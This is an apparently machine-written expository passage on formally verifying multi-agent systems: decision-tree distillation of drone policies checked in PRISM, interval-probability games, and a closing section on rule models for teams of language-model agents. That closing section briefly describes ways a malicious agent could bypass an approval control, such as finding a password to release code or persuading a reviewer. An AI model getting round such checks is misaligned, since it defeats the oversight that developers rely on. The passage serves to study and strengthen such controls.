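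The next table shows which answers each method can give, according to Hosseini and colleagues. "Until" stands for properties such as "the craft stays in its corridor until it lands", which also require that the craft eventually lands.

| Method | Always | Eventually | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking K steps | can refute | can prove | can prove or refute |
| Lassos | no answer | can refute | can refute |
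| Invariants | can prove | can refute | can refute |

Together, the methods can prove or refute some properties of every kind in the table, but not all. For instance, none of them proves the property in the earlier example where x doubles at each step, because no deadline works for every run. Proving it requires an argument about progress, namely that any positive value that keeps doubling must eventually reach 1. Lyapunov functions support similar arguments.

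### Replacing the networks with a finite model

Many unbounded questions become decidable if we replace the networks with a model that has finitely many states. The result then applies to the model, so we also have to show how closely the model matches the networks.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) try this with drones that search for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. At each step, a drone sends one of 128 messages to other drones within range, and a trained network chooses its next move. An episode ends when the drones have captured all the targets or after 200 steps.

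A decision tree learns to imitate each drone's network from 100,000 of that network's decisions. The tree picks a move through a series of simple tests, such as whether the nearest target is within a certain distance, using features like distances and recent messages. In the main test, with five drones, the trees chose the same move as the networks in 97.9% of new cases, compared with 78.2% when they used only the raw observations.

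Farooq and Iqbal then translate the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that computes the probabilities of events in finite systems. A joint model of five drones would be too large, so they model two drones at a time and represent the others by statistics from simulated flights. The probability of any collision is at most the sum of the collision probabilities for all the pairs. Checking took 52 minutes for five drones (10 pairs) and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven (21 pairs).

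The five-drone model satisfied 16 of 18 properties. Its collision probability was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. The model failed the other two properties because its probability of capturing all three targets within 200 steps was 43.8%, below the required 50%, and the drones did not divide up their roles often enough. Several properties have no deadline as written, but Farooq and Iqbal evaluate all of them over 200-step episodes, so the results cover only 200 steps.

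### What the other 2.1% does to the guarantee

A drone's tree and network disagree in 2.1% of decisions. Each drone makes up to 200 decisions per episode, so the two disagree an average of 4.2 times in a full-length episode. If the disagreements were independent, the tree and network would agree throughout in only 1.4% of such episodes. One different move can lead a drone into situations that the modelled drone never faces.

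Farooq and Iqbal prove a bound for the worst case, in which any disagreement could cause a collision. The network's collision probability is at most the tree's probability plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement:

0.003 + 200 · 0.021 ≈ 4.2.

Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound guarantees nothing, as they acknowledge. To keep the bound under 1%, the tree would have to match the network in at least 99.9965% of decisions. They point out that only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was close enough to make a collision likely. But that still leaves about 0.3 disagreements per drone in a full-length episode, far too many for the bound to be useful.

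The evidence about the networks therefore comes from simulation. In 10,000 episodes, the original networks had a collision rate of 0.2%, and the other safety results compared were within 0.6 percentage points of the model's. The probability of capturing all the targets differed by 4.4 points. These simulations are good evidence for 200-step episodes with random starting positions, but they would be equally good without the tree. The tree helps engineers understand why the drones act as they do and lets them compute exact probabilities for the model.

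The statistics for the other drones add further error. Farooq and Iqbal estimate it at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs in a team of seven. Added to their estimated collision probability of 0.41% for seven drones, this would give a worst case of about 2.1%. That is above the 1% limit, although they say the total stays well below it.

### Allowing for uncertain probabilities

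One way to account for errors like these is to give the model a range for each probability instead of a single number. Farooq and Iqbal expect that using ranges for the other drones' behaviour would raise their collision bound from 0.3% to about 0.8%. Ranges would not fix the mismatch between the trees and the networks, because the mismatch in any particular situation could differ greatly from the 2.1% average.

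The games of He and Parker, in which nature picks the worst probabilities within such ranges, also work without a time limit.

Suppose a drone reaches its target in a given step with a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 and crashes with a probability between 0.0005 and 0.002. Otherwise it tries again. If the two probabilities are *p* and *q*, the chance *v* that it eventually reaches the target without crashing satisfies

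v = p + (1 − p − q) · v,  so  v = p/(p + q).

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.001, this is 99.0%. The worst case within the ranges is p = 0.09 and q = 0.002, which gives 97.8%. The 97.8% guarantee holds for all time, provided the true probabilities lie within the ranges.

In larger games, an algorithm finds the value by updating it repeatedly. For each state and each combination of actions, nature first gives every outcome its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first. This leaves an ordinary one-off game between the agents, which the algorithm solves to update the value of the state. When two agents have directly opposed interests, He and Parker prove that the value is the same whether nature picks the probabilities before or after the agents choose their actions. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to solve nature's problem again for every strategy.

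The method handled games with over 2 million states within two hours when the agents' interests were directly opposed. In one test with 1.2 million states, using ranges was slightly faster than using exact probabilities because the updates converged sooner. For agents with separate goals, the limit was about 400,000 states, because the algorithm has to find equilibria at every state and discard those that fail for some probabilities within the ranges. For a game in which two robots cross a grid within 12 steps, this took 2,896 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for exact probabilities.

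He and Parker also require the probability range of every possible outcome to exclude zero. This is awkward for safety, because engineers often don't know whether a rare failure can happen at all. They can't give such a failure a range from 0 to 0.001, so they must either leave it out or assume that it happens with at least some small probability.

### Teams of language-model agents

None of these exact methods comes close to handling a language model. Each VerticalCAS network in the two-aircraft experiments has about 13,000 weights, and verifying a few seconds of flight could take more than an hour. A small language model with a billion weights is nearly 80,000 times as large. Language models also typically use the exponential function, so they are not piecewise linear and the MILP encoding doesn't apply to them directly.

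Listing their states is no easier, because a model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs.

However, we can build a finite model of the rules around the agents and let each language model choose any action the rules permit. Suppose one agent writes code, another approves it and a third releases it. Under the rules, the third agent can release code only after an approval. We want to prove that the team never releases unapproved code.

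A model checker would find a violation that takes four steps. The first agent writes the code, the second approves it, the first changes it, and the third releases the changed version. If we add a rule that any change cancels the approval, the property holds for runs of any length. The proof doesn't depend on what the language models write, so it remains valid even if they are mistaken or malicious, or if we replace them with newer ones.

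The proof only covers actions in the finite model, though, so it doesn't apply if an agent can find a password and release the code some other way. The model also leaves out the content of messages, so the proof can't show that the reviewer read the code, or that the writer didn't persuade the reviewer to approve something dangerous.

Goals are harder to prove than safety in such a model. "The team eventually releases the code" is false if the reviewer can refuse forever. To prove it, we could assume that the reviewer approves each version with a probability between, say, 0.2 and 0.4. But we would have to estimate that range from tests, and a language model's behaviour may change with the task or the wording of a message. The range would then be wrong, and any guarantee that relies on it might be wrong too.
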